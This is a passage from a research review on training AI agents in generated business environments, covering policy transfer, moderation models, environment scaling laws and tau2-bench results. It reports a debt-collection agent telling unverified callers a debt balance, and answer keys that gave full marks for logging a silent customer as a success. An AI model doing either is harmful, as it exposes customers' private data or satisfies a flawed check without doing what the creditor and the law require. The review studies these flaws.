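Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also audited their procedures and the tests derived from them, and found 11 defects. The tests exposed eight of these, including some serious ones. In about 1% of the generated conversations, the agent told an unverified caller the balance of the debt, which the law forbids. In 15%, an example meant to show how to correct a mistake used an amount the caller had never mentioned.

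Randomization caused another defect. Eight procedures and two test specifications contained 56 hard-coded sentence numbers, which pointed to the wrong sentences after the program shuffled the list. An agent that read the text carefully would have been misled, much as it would be by a policy document in which a changed refund window contradicts the rule on store credit.

The tests missed the other three defects:

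- Three procedures treated a silent customer as a successful call.
- Three procedures used data fields as scratch space, so the recorded data could be wrong.
- In 441 of 970 recorded calls, internal notes from the generator appeared in a field meant for customers.

In these cases, the instructions, training examples and answer key all contained the same mistake. An agent that learned from the examples to record silence as a success would have received full marks, while one that recorded the call more sensibly would have failed.

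The high scores therefore show that the agent does what the file requires, which isn't always what the creditor or the law requires. The tests also cover only part of each file. In the largest procedure, a program can check 8 of the 35 constraints. The study doesn't measure whether the agent follows the other 27, which are ordinary sentences in the instructions and most resemble the text of a normal policy document.

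Randomization multiplies such mistakes, because a fault in one original procedure can pass to every procedure derived from it. But it can also help reveal them. The fixed sentence numbers, for example, would have caused no trouble if the order of the list had never changed.

### Training on a single policy

By contrast, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, trained a model on a single policy and tested it on others, but the task is quite different. Their policy, GlassGate, has nine rules that decide whether an AI agent's request may go ahead. The model doesn't have to obey these rules and is never shown them. It is given one request and the decision, and has to explain the decision with as few facts as possible.

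For example, GlassGate blocks any request to email credentials to a public website. The best explanation is three facts: the message contains credentials, the destination is public, and the tool sends data out. If the model also lists the caller's role, the explanation is still sufficient, because the facts still guarantee the block, but it is no longer minimal. The model has 30 turns to find this explanation by asking how the policy would decide an altered request or whether a set of facts is sufficient.

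Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 examples of a simple method. The method starts with all ten facts about a request, tries removing each in turn, and keeps a fact only if the explanation fails without it. The trained model gave an exact answer for 92% of new requests under GlassGate, but only 48% under three public policies it had never seen. Its explanations under those policies were still sufficient 94% of the time, but they often included unnecessary facts.

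The new policies weren't simply harder. With an added instruction to drop unnecessary facts, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no special training, was exact in 75% of GlassGate cases and all 47 cases from the public policies.

The trained model had learned a routine that suited GlassGate. When a policy had only three facts, it still made about ten checks, even though its input listed the facts and three checks would have been enough. This resembles an agent that keeps applying a 30-day refund window when its policy document gives a different number.

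Training on several policies didn't solve the problem by itself. Arunkumar and colleagues trained another copy of the model on five public policies and tested it on GlassGate. It was exact in 92% of cases on the policies it had trained on, but in only 28% on GlassGate. The untrained model had scored 0%, so some of the training carried over. However, this copy had only 80 training examples, and five policies are few compared with the 297 procedures in the debt-collection study.

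The source of the examples mattered too. A copy trained on 148 solutions by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 was less accurate on GlassGate, at 53%, but lost almost no accuracy on the public policies, where it scored 50%. Those solutions were less uniform than the fixed method's, which may have made it harder to learn a rigid routine. The copy also tended to list few facts, which helps when the right answer is short, and it never gave an exact answer on the one public policy with ten facts.

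These results show that a model can master a procedure under one policy and apply it badly under another. They provide little evidence of how well a model reads written rules, because the models were given none. The debt-collection agent, by contrast, had the new procedure in its input, which should make the transfer easier.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains one copy of an agent on fixed business rules and another on randomized rules, then compares them on a policy document neither saw in training. The closest controlled comparisons come from games and content-moderation models.

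Lin and colleagues, who showed that models memorize fixed instructions in Sokoban, also trained models on varied ones. For every training example, they replaced the words for the four moves with random words and explained in the instructions what each word meant. They also varied the instructions for a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king always counted as 10 in the fixed instructions, but could also have other values, such as 7, 8 and 9, in the varied ones.

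The card game is the closer parallel to a refund window, because a stated number changes the right answer. The table shows the success rates of the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on instructions that it had not seen:

| Training examples | Sokoban with renamed moves | Face cards all worth 5 or 7 | Face cards worth more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, answers only | 0% | 23% to 25% | 6% to 7% |
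| Varied instructions, answers only | 84% to 92% | 70% to 71% | 7% to 9% |
| Fixed instructions, written-out reasoning | 22% to 80% | 90% | 85% to 86% |
| Varied instructions, written-out reasoning | 97% to 100% | 93% | 89% to 90% |

When the model learned only from answers, varied instructions made a very large difference. They also made the model stop following the old rules. In the "fake" environment, which still rewards the old move names, success fell from 93% to zero. Success on ordinary Sokoban games fell only slightly, from 98% to 91%.

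The gain did not extend to face cards worth more than 10. Numbers that large never appeared in training, so the model may have interpreted the new rule correctly but failed at the arithmetic. A customer-service agent might similarly interpret an unusual fee correctly but miscalculate the refund.

Varied instructions can help less when a model writes out its reasoning. In the card game, a model that learned to reason from fixed instructions already did well under new ones, and varied instructions added only about 3 to 5 points. In Sokoban, varied instructions still helped a great deal. Many agents now reason in writing before they act, so varied instructions could help them much less than the results from models that only give answers suggest.

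The figures are probably somewhat too high. Lin and colleagues saved each model at several stages of training and reported the stage with the best average score, an average that included the tests on new instructions. A developer who can't see next year's policy document can't choose a model this way. But choosing the best stage can't explain a difference between 0% and more than 80%.

### Comparisons from content moderation

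Moderation models are closer to customer service agents in that they apply written policies, but they only judge an image or a text and don't have to carry out a series of steps.

Song, Xu and colleagues trained their image moderators with and without random changes to the order and labels of the rules. The changes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, from 65.7 to 72.9. But on held-out policies, the model's score for changing its verdict when the policy changed fell from 67.2 to 57.5.

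Further training on matched pairs of policies for the same image raised the average F1 score to 76.9, but only with an additional loss that compares the two verdicts. Without that loss, the score fell to 59.2, below its level before training on pairs. In theory, ordinary SFT on such pairs should also encourage the model to read the policy, but in this experiment the pairs alone weren't enough.

Even a model trained on many different policies may not rely on the one it receives. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the list, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a moderation model trained to apply rules written by its users, changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model without this training, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

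The comparison with plain Qwen3-4B could be misleading. It was poor at detecting violations with the full list, so it may tend to answer "safe", which is the correct verdict after the deletion. The reasoning version is a better comparison because its F1 score with the full list was close to DynaGuard's (55.1 and 56.6), yet it was far more likely to give the correct verdict after the deletion. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen was unaffected.

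DynaGuard may have made this mistake because it judged the conversation by what usually counted as a violation in its many training policies. Similarly, if nearly every shop in its training refused refunds for used goods, the kitchen shop's agent might refuse them even for a new shop whose document leaves out that rule. Developers can test for this by deleting a rule as well as by changing its value.

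Li and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in their own model by never showing it the same list of rules twice. The model reached 72.2% accuracy on a test that included shuffled lists and deleted rules, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. It is half the size of DynaGuard-8B but also differs in its training data and in how it reasons, so the result doesn't show what the varied lists contributed.

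Practice with written policies can also have a narrow effect. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small moderation model whose score on one policy benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3 when its training included policies from that benchmark's training set. The test policies were new to the model but came from the same area as the training policies, much like a new debt-collection procedure for an agent that has already trained on several. The gains on two other benchmarks were minor.

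### Transfer and revisions in agents

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained an agent with feedback from a program that checks tool calls against security rules. The share of attempts with a violation fell from 34.8% to 16.7% in an office domain whose rules and tasks were absent from training. Most of the gain was on tools that the office domain shared with the training domains, so Yu doesn't claim that the agent learned to understand policies in general.

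The closest example from a working business is Meituan's customer-service agent, which Jiang and colleagues train on a mix of old and new procedures so that it learns to follow whichever version it receives.

Over five rounds of training on corrections of the agent's own mistakes, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, and success in simulated cases, which a program builds from the latest procedures, rose from 93.0% to 94.1%. Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of learning from the corrections, but didn't compare training on mixed versions of the procedures with training on a single version. The improvement may have come only from the corrections, so the agent might have done as well if every example had followed the same version.

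## How varied are the generated businesses, and does adding more of them help?

Agents that train in more generated businesses usually score higher on tests of tool use, although the gains tend to shrink as the number grows. In most experiments, more businesses also meant more training tasks, so it is hard to tell which helped. No experiment seems to have varied only the number of policy documents.

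### What a count can hide

A large collection can consist mostly of near-copies. The 340 procedures in the Thai telephone study, for example, all came from eight originals. A more informative number would give little weight to repeats. Ecologists use such a measure for species, and it works equally well for rules. If p_i is the share of businesses in which a rule has its i-th value, the effective number of values is

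1 / Σ p_i².

Suppose a language model invents 1,000 shops. In 900 of them the refund window is 30 days, and the remaining 100 are split evenly among ten other windows. The collection contains eleven different windows, but the effective number is 1/(0.9² + 10 × 0.01²), or about 1.2. If the shops had 25 equally common windows, the effective number would be 25.

Developers mostly report counts and categories of environments. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe 1,978 environments. For each one, an agent searched the web for data on a theme and a second agent wrote the tools. They grouped the themes into 50 clusters, which three annotators merged into 20 broad categories. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned lists of tools from a public dataset and other sources into 422 environments. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 85, using a search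 agent that looks at the existing environments and proposes new ones to fill gaps. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAPI, an Apple pipeline that made 64 apps.

| Pipeline | Businesses | Tools | Tools per business | Reported variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World | 1,978 | 19,822 | 10 | Spread over 20 broad and 50 narrower categories |
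| ToolVerse | 422 | 4,438 | 11 | Spread over eight fields |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 842 | 10 | Spread over seven domains |
| SynthAPI | 64 | 10,472 | 164 | Equal numbers in eight categories; share of tools that the tasks use |

The counts are not comparable, because the average SynthAPI app has about 16 times as many tools as the average business from the other three pipelines. The categories show which lines of business a collection includes, but not whether two shops in the same category differ in more than their names. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of their environments overlap but give no measurement. Agent World Model and EnvScaler remove near-duplicates while planning their businesses, but this doesn't show how similar the remaining ones are.

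Businesses from one pipeline also share a format. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists EnvScaler, AutoForge and AgentScaler among the systems that add tasks and scenarios within one shared type of environment.

Tasks may also leave many of a business's tools unused. Szot and colleagues found that even with 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks in the median app used only 51% of its tools. ToolVerse addresses this by sampling sequences of tool calls until they cover as many of the tools as possible.

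### Three scaling curves

Agent-World reports the longest curve of score against number of environments. Dong and colleagues trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, then tested them on database work, web search, multi-turn tool calls and τ²-bench's airline domain. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. It rose steeply between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that.

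The web search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for about half of the overall gain. Of the four tests, only the airline test gives the agent a policy document. The total gain of 20.1 points also overstates the benefit of adding businesses. It is measured from Qwen3-8B's average score of 18.4% before any of this training, so it includes the benefit of being trained on tool use at all. The rise in score between 10 and 1,978 environments is a fairer measure of what more businesses add.

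Zhou, Yue and colleagues trained the same model on between 100 and 422 environments. They tested it on τ²-bench and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model makes the right tool calls over a conversation:

| Training environments | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.88% | 27.87% |
| 100 | 35.00% | 27.33% |
| 200 | 35.75% | 27.57% |
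| 300 | 36.00% | 32.12% |
| 422 | 37.50% | 32.37% |

On BFCL, the first 100 environments brought 6.1 of the 8.6 points gained. On τ²-bench, the first 200 brought no gain, and almost all of it came with the next 100. Perhaps those 100 included something useful for τ²-bench, or that training run went better. Zhou, Yue and colleagues averaged four test runs, which doesn't remove differences between training runs. The training method mattered as much as the number of environments. With all 422 environments, different versions of the RL algorithm also scored between 27.33% and 32.37% on τ²-bench.

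Xu and colleagues compared all 85 of their environments with random subsets of 50 and 75, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. All three models' BFCL scores rose with each increase in the number of environments. The scores rose less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. But going from 75 to 85 added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the earlier increase, so it would have helped less even if every environment were equally useful.

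Developers can also choose where to add tasks. Dong and colleagues tested agents in a sample of environments, had a model identify where the agents did worst, and generated new tasks for those environments. Two rounds of this raised EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent from 37.9% to 41.6% on τ²-bench. They did not compare this with an equal amount of untargeted training, so the extra training alone may explain the gain.

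### More businesses or more tasks?

If every business comes with ten tasks, going from 100 businesses to 400 also quadruples the number of tasks, so any improvement could come from extra practice rather than variety. ToolVerse keeps at most ten training items per environment, so 100 environments can supply no more than 1,000 of the full set's 2,987. Zhou, Yue and colleagues credit variety, but their experiment doesn't separate it from extra practice. In describing their scaling experiment, Dong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the number of tasks fixed. EnvFactory has the same problem if its smaller subsets also contained fewer conversations, as seems likely.

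A cleaner test varies the number of domains while holding the total number of tasks constant. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this with environments generated from scratch. According to Szot and colleagues, more variety helped, but the experiment didn't examine whether the best balance between the number of domains and tasks per domain changes with the total number of tasks.

*DIVE* (2026) directly compares variety and quantity for agents that research answers to questions. One set of models trained on 12,000 examples each, with tools from one to four domains. Another set used only search and browsing tools and trained on 12,000 to 48,000 examples. Adding domains improved scores on outside benchmarks more than adding examples, which mainly helped on tasks like those in training. Variety also helped RL slightly more than SFT, with RL's lead growing from 4.6 points with one domain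 to 5.6 with four.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to comparing many businesses with many versions of one. With a fixed computing budget, it compares sets of 64 environments, ranging from 64 structural variants of one world to eight variants of each of eight worlds. In all three domains tested, including software engineering, each doubling of the number of worlds raised success in worlds kept out of training, though by less each time.

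By analogy, training on eight companies with eight versions each would work better than training on 64 versions of the kitchen shop. But the experiment tested at most eight worlds, so it doesn't show that variants are useless or that 64 separate worlds would be best.

### SynthAPI's four controls

Szot and colleagues varied four properties of the training data separately. In SynthAPI, a language model first lists what a user can do in an app, such as start a return or apply a promo code, then writes the database structure and the tools. For each task, it writes a short instruction, a verifier, a starting database and a program that solves the task. The pipeline keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the starting database and accepts the database after the program has run.

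The four controls would work like this for the kitchen shop:

| Control | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of apps | The kitchen shop, a bank and a music service |
| T | Tasks per app | Returning a kettle, ordering a pan |
| S | Starting databases per task | The same request with different orders on record |
| D | Batches of data in each database | More orders that have nothing to do with the request |

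The number of training tasks is N = A × T × S. D makes the right record harder to find without adding tasks.

The pipeline produced 458,752 tasks. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, tried each task up to four times, and its first successful attempt became a training example. Szot and colleagues used different selections of these examples to train 849 models by SFT, starting from Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They chose SFT because running RL for every combination would have cost too much.

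For this analysis, they tested the models on four new SynthAPI apps and on AppWorld, an outside benchmark with nine simulated apps for everyday tasks. They converted each result to a common scale:

normalized score = (success after training − success before) / (best success of any trained model − success before).

A model that training hasn't improved scores 0, and one that matches the best result on every test scores 1.

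The best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, while 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upward. Szot and colleagues suggest that with few tasks, an agent learns faster if it can practice repeatedly with the same tools and data.

The best number of databases per task likewise rose with the number of training tasks. It was one for up to 512 tasks, two for up to 4,096, and four beyond that. With many tasks, repeating a request with different records helped more than writing a new request. The largest amount of irrelevant data also gave much better results when there were many tasks.

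Szot and colleagues found a similar pattern for apps in data from SimSAT, a pipeline in which a language model simulates the tools. With 128 to 512 tasks, using 32 apps generally gave worse results than using 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 gave better results than 16. This suggests the pattern isn't specific to SynthAPI, though the test covers a much smaller range.

### A formula for the best mixture

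Szot and colleagues summarized these results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the normalized score from the four controls:

score = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited tasks per app. Doubling the number of apps, the databases per task or the data in each database raises this ceiling. The constant c₀ sets its starting level, and c_A controls how much each doubling raises it.

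The second factor is the fraction of the ceiling that the model reaches with T tasks per app. The constant b₀ sets where this fraction starts, b_T sets how quickly it rises each time T doubles, and ν adjusts the shape of the curve. Szot and colleagues fitted all five constants separately for each model size. For the 9-billion-parameter model, c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46.

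With one database per task and a moderate amount of irrelevant data (D = 2), these constants give the following predictions:

| Training tasks | Score with 8 apps | Score with 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The ceiling is 0.67 for a model trained on eight apps and 0.80 for one trained on 64. With 512 tasks in total, however, the eight-app model gets 64 tasks per app and reaches about 90% of its ceiling, while the 64-app model gets only eight per app and reaches about 65%. More tasks would therefore leave the eight-app model little room to improve.

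To test the law, Szot and colleagues fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most computing power, then predicted those runs. The predicted runs used up to 16 times as much computing power as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a law based only on the total number of tasks. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the value of a training set, at least for data from this pipeline.

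The law is less informative about the number of businesses because it multiplies A, S and D together, and so assumes that doubling the apps raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the databases or the irrelevant data. Writing more records for an existing shop may be much easier than creating a new shop. Fitting a separate constant for each control could show which matters most.

Szot and colleagues also compared two mixtures with 32,768 tasks each. The first had 32 apps, 1,024 tasks per app, one database per task and D = 2. The second had 64 apps, 128 tasks per app, four databases per task and D = 4. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts 0.75 for the first mixture and 0.83 for the second. Measured success rose from 53.0% with the first mixture to 56.2% with the second on AppWorld's harder tasks, and from 56% to 63% on the new SynthAPI apps. But A·S·D was 16 times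 as large in the second mixture, while the number of apps only doubled.

### Do more businesses beat better ones?

Comparisons between pipelines also suggest that the number of businesses is a weak guide. The table combines BFCL multi-turn scores from Szot and colleagues with the sizes of the earlier training sets from Xu and colleagues:

| Training data | Businesses | Tasks | Score, Qwen3-4B | Score, Qwen3-8B |
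|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.5% | 41.3% |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8% | 42.3% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0% | 51.9% |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| SynthAPI | 64 | 458,752 | 50.5% | 55.6% |

For the smaller model, scores rise as the number of businesses falls, but the pipelines also differ in their tools, tasks and training methods, so this doesn't show that fewer businesses are better. SynthAPI used SFT on a far larger set of examples, while EnvScaler and EnvFactory combined SFT with RL. SynthAPI had about 178 times as many tasks as EnvFactory but scored only 2 points higher on the smaller model. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show which pipeline uses its data more effectively.

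On AppWorld's harder tasks, the full SynthAPI set also beat SimSAT, by 7.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 11.6 for the 9-billion-parameter model. A large dataset did not guarantee improvement. Szot and colleagues trained models on Nemotron-Agentic, Nvidia's collection of about 335,000 simulated tool interactions. These models did worse than untrained ones in five of eight comparisons, perhaps because the interactions were short and simple.

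Better mixtures of SynthAPI data didn't always help either. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 47.5% of AppWorld's ordinary tasks before training, 39.3% after training on the first 32,768-task mixture and 47.0% after the second. Training on the full dataset, with four passes through the examples, raised its score to 81.0%.

SynthAPI has no simulated user and no policy document. Every instruction is clear and complete, so the agent never has to ask a question or refuse a customer. A task consists only of the instruction, the verifier, the starting database and the solution, and the agent's prompt gives general advice on using tools. An app's code may enforce some rules, but the scaling law doesn't measure whether an agent can find a rule in a document and follow it.

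### When training hurts other domains

More training can also make an agent worse outside the domains it trained on. To test this, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RL in one of four environments at a time and evaluated it in the others. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, which has household tasks; SciWorld, which has laboratory tasks; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

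The experiments started from two models. The first had a short round of RL in WebShop. The second also had SFT on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, because the first almost never succeeded in SciWorld. After further training in one environment, success in another fell in 16 of 18 comparisons across the two models. For example, further training in WebShop cut the first model's success on household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%.

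This differs from the scaling curves, where training mostly helped on outside benchmarks. But those agents trained in many businesses and took tests that also involved calling tools, while the agents of Liu, Guan and colleagues trained in one environment and took tests in very different ones. A generated collection of mostly similar shops might have some of the same effect as a single environment.

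The amount of damage depended on the training environment, but realism didn't explain the difference. Using the second starting model, Liu, Guan and colleagues ranked the environments by how well agents trained in them did elsewhere:

| Training environment | Rank elsewhere | Average length of a state description | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 1 | 2,851 characters | 43.5 |
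| Sokoban | 2 | 3,114 characters | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3 | 3,063 characters | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 1,572 characters | 42.0 |

The two best environments had long descriptions and tasks that took many steps. Training on the abstract puzzle preserved more ability in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did (13.0% against 10.0%), even though ALFWorld's tasks are much more like SciWorld's. With only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking, and Liu, Guan and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

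They then tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions in about half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for instance, the agent might read that a wall was blue. This raised average success in other environments by 1 to 5 percentage points in all six comparisons. The result resembles SynthAPI's gain from irrelevant records and the robot's gain from irrelevant objects on the table. A kitchen shop with many similar orders may therefore be better for training than one with only the relevant order.

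The extra text reduced the damage, but in 14 of 15 cases, success in the other environment was still lower than before training.

Earlier SFT gave more protection against losses from RL, but only in the environments it covered. The second model had seen WebShop examples during SFT, and its success in WebShop fell by 11% after RL in Sokoban, compared with 56% for the first model. Neither model had seen Sokoban examples during SFT, and after RL in WebShop, success in Sokoban rose by 2% for the first model but fell by 36% for the second. Developers who add generated businesses therefore need to check whether an agent gets worse at some tasks as well as whether it improves at others.

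### The missing experiment on policy documents

The environments in Agent-World, ToolVerse, EnvFactory and SynthAPI have data and tools but no policy document, so their scaling curves show the effect of practice with more tools and records, but not with more written rules. LOGIGEN gives each business its own policy document, database and tools, so adding businesses would change all three at once. The debt-collection study trained on all 297 of its procedures together and didn't try using fewer.

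The experiments with rules for rewriting text did vary the number of rules, and using more rules helped. Business agents probably also benefit from many policy documents, but they could need quite a different number.

The finding that more worlds are better than more variants doesn't show whether generating businesses is better than changing rules. The variants in that experiment differed in structure, and the tests didn't measure whether an agent noticed a changed rule.

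## How do agents trained in generated businesses score on outside benchmarks?

Training in generated environments usually raises scores on outside benchmarks, sometimes by a lot. LOGIGEN, the pipeline that writes a policy document for every business, reports the largest gain, with its agent going from solving 40.7% of τ²-bench to 79.5%. Whether such a gain means the agent can follow an unseen policy depends on how much of the test was new to it.

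### Four degrees of novelty

A developer could test an agent that trained in the kitchen shop in four ways:

| What is new | Example | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New customers of the same shop, with the same policy document | The agent can apply rules that it may have memorized |
| Policy | A shoe shop with different refund rules | It can apply new rules to a familiar kind of request |
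| Domain | An airline | It can also cope with unfamiliar tools, records and requests |
| Tool format | Tool calls in a notation that never appeared in training | Its skill doesn't depend on one notation |

A test can combine a new format with any of the others. Many tool-use benchmarks have no policy document, so testing an agent on them in a new domain provides little evidence of how well it follows a policy.

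### Scores on τ²-bench

The table gives success rates in percent before and after training. All the base models belong to Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The 30B-A3B model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time.

| Agent | Base model | Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler, Fang and colleagues | 8B | SFT | 41.2 → 58.8 | 30.5 → 44.0 | 23.5 → 45.4 |
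| AgentScaler | 30B-A3B | SFT | 58.8 → 70.2 | 58.0 → 60.0 | 26.3 → 55.3 |
| AutoForge, Cai and colleagues | 30B-A3B | SFT, then RL | 58.8 → 74.8 | 58.0 → 62.0 | 26.3 → 76.3 |
| EnvScaler, retested by Wang and colleagues | 8B | SFT, then RL | 34.4 → 49.6 | 26.5 → 31.5 | 18.4 → 32.7 |
| Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues | 8B | RL | 34.4 → 41.2 | 26.5 → 38.5 | 18.4 → 23.5 |
| LOGIGEN, Zeng and colleagues | 8B | SFT, then RL | 38.6 → 79.5 | 30.5 → 54.7 | 23.3 → 81.3 |
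| LOGIGEN | 32B | SFT, then RL | 53.3 → 85.1 | 42.0 → 64.7 | 26.9 → 88.6 |

Wang and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark, which may be one reason why their starting scores are lower.

With enough examples, SFT alone can produce nearly all of LOGIGEN's gain. LOGIGEN's larger agent trained in two stages. SFT on about 3,000 example conversations raised its overall score from 40.7% to 62.7%, and RL then raised it to 79.5%. Zeng and colleagues also trained a copy by SFT alone, on 20,000 examples, and it reached 77.5%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT alone did slightly better overall than the two stages together (72.1% against 71.8%), and clearly better in the airline domain (61.5% against 54.7%).

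LOGIGEN's agents imitated DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, which scores 80.4% on τ²-bench. The agents may mainly have learned to act like a model that was already good at such tasks. That could include checking the policy document, if DeepSeek-V3.2 does so.

Telecom accounts for more than half of the larger agent's gain. AutoForge's telecom score also rose by 50 points, after training in only ten environments. Telecom tasks require the agent to talk a customer through a repair, and both pipelines train with simulated customers. Agent World Model doesn't, and its telecom score rose by only 5 points. Much of the telecom gain may therefore come from practice in guiding a customer, although the pipelines differ in many other ways.

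### The airline as a test of reading

None of these papers' main results separate tasks that depend on an unusual rule from tasks an agent could solve by common sense. The airline domain is the best available substitute for that separation, because GPT-4o's success rate fell far more there than in retail when the policy document was removed.

LOGIGEN's agents gained 23 to 24 points in the airline domain, more than any other agent in the table. LOGIGEN is the only one of these pipelines that generates full policy documents, so its airline gain is the most encouraging sign that such documents help.

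The choice of model to imitate could explain the difference, however, because both agents finished within about two points of the model they imitated. AgentScaler's examples came from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scores 58.0% in the airline domain. The 30B-A3B base model scored the same before training, so it had little to learn there by imitation, and it ended at 60.0%. LOGIGEN's examples came from a model that scores 63.8%, and its larger agent ended at 64.7%.

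The airline domain also has only 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points. Training in Agent World Model's environments raised the airline score by 12 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 for a 14-billion-parameter one, but lowered it by 2 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

The gains also shrink when an agent has to succeed every time. Fang and colleagues ran each task four times with their 30B-A3B agent:

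| τ²-bench | Base model | AgentScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 45.3% | 62.5% |
| Success on all four attempts | 27.7% | 30.6% |
| Airline, success on all four attempts | 34% | 24% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. In the airline domain, the trained agent was less reliable than the model it started from. LOGIGEN's agents are also inconsistent. After SFT alone, the 32-billion-parameter agent solved 81.6% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 56.1% on all four attempts.

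### How new were the tests?

| Agent | Test | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | τ-bench, τ²-bench | The tasks, and perhaps the policy |
| AutoForge | τ-bench, τ²-bench | The tasks, and perhaps the policy |
| LOGIGEN | τ²-bench | The policy |
| EnvScaler | τ-bench, τ²-bench | The policy, and perhaps the domain |
| Agent World Model | τ²-bench | The policy, the use of a policy document, and talking to a customer |
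| CodeGym | τ-bench, τ²-bench | The domain, the use of a policy document, and talking to a customer |
| AgentScaler, AutoForge | ACEBench | The tools and the tool format |

LOGIGEN's training businesses include travel agencies, company travel portals, shops with after-sales support, and telecom support desks, so its agents had practiced in all three of τ²-bench's domains, but under other policies. This makes the benchmark a useful test of whether an agent reads its policy document, because an agent also faces a new policy in a familiar domain when a company revises its rules. It is hard to know how new the benchmark's policies were to these agents, however, because τ-bench's documents are public, and a language model that has seen them might reproduce parts of them when it writes the rules for an invented shop.

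AgentScaler's training was closer to the benchmarks. It had a general stage and then a specialized one, which Fang and colleagues say focused primarily on τ-bench and τ²-bench. They don't say whether the specialized stage used the benchmarks' own policy documents, but if it did, only the test tasks were new to the agents.

Cai and colleagues class τ-bench and τ²-bench as in-domain tests for AutoForge, seemingly at least partly because both benchmarks use the same style of conversation and tool call as the training data. The label doesn't necessarily mean that AutoForge trained on an airline's rules.

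EnvScaler's scores are harder to interpret because it builds its environments from existing collections of tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that these collections overlap with τ²-bench, since EnvScaler's agents did well there but got worse on two other benchmarks. An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that overlap may matter less than expected. They ranked their environments by similarity to those in BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both models improved by about the same amount. But they didn't repeat the experiment with τ-bench, where rules matter more.

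All the τ²-bench scores also depend on the same three policy documents. If developers keep revising a pipeline until its τ²-bench score rises, the pipeline can become tailored to those three documents even if no test task enters the training data. A good result on three documents also doesn't show how much an agent's success would vary across a hundred.

### Training without any business

An agent can improve its τ-bench score without training in a business. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, turned programming problems into tool-use tasks. In one task, the agent has to find the number closest to a target K in a sorted list it can't see. One tool returns K and the length of the list, another returns the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer. If the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and K is 8, the agent earns a reward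 of 1 for submitting 9 and 0 for anything else.

A language model makes such a task by rewriting the reusable parts of an existing solution to the problem as tools. It then writes ten programs that try to solve the task with those tools, and the pipeline keeps the environment if at least one program passes every test. Du and colleagues also removed tasks that needed fewer than 10 tool calls and tasks that an untrained model solved in more than a quarter of its attempts. This left about 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 starting configurations and no customers or policy documents.

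RL in these environments raised the average τ-bench score of Qwen2.5-32B by 8.7 points. The table compares this with the gains of agents that trained in generated businesses:

| Agent | Base model | Retail | Airline | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
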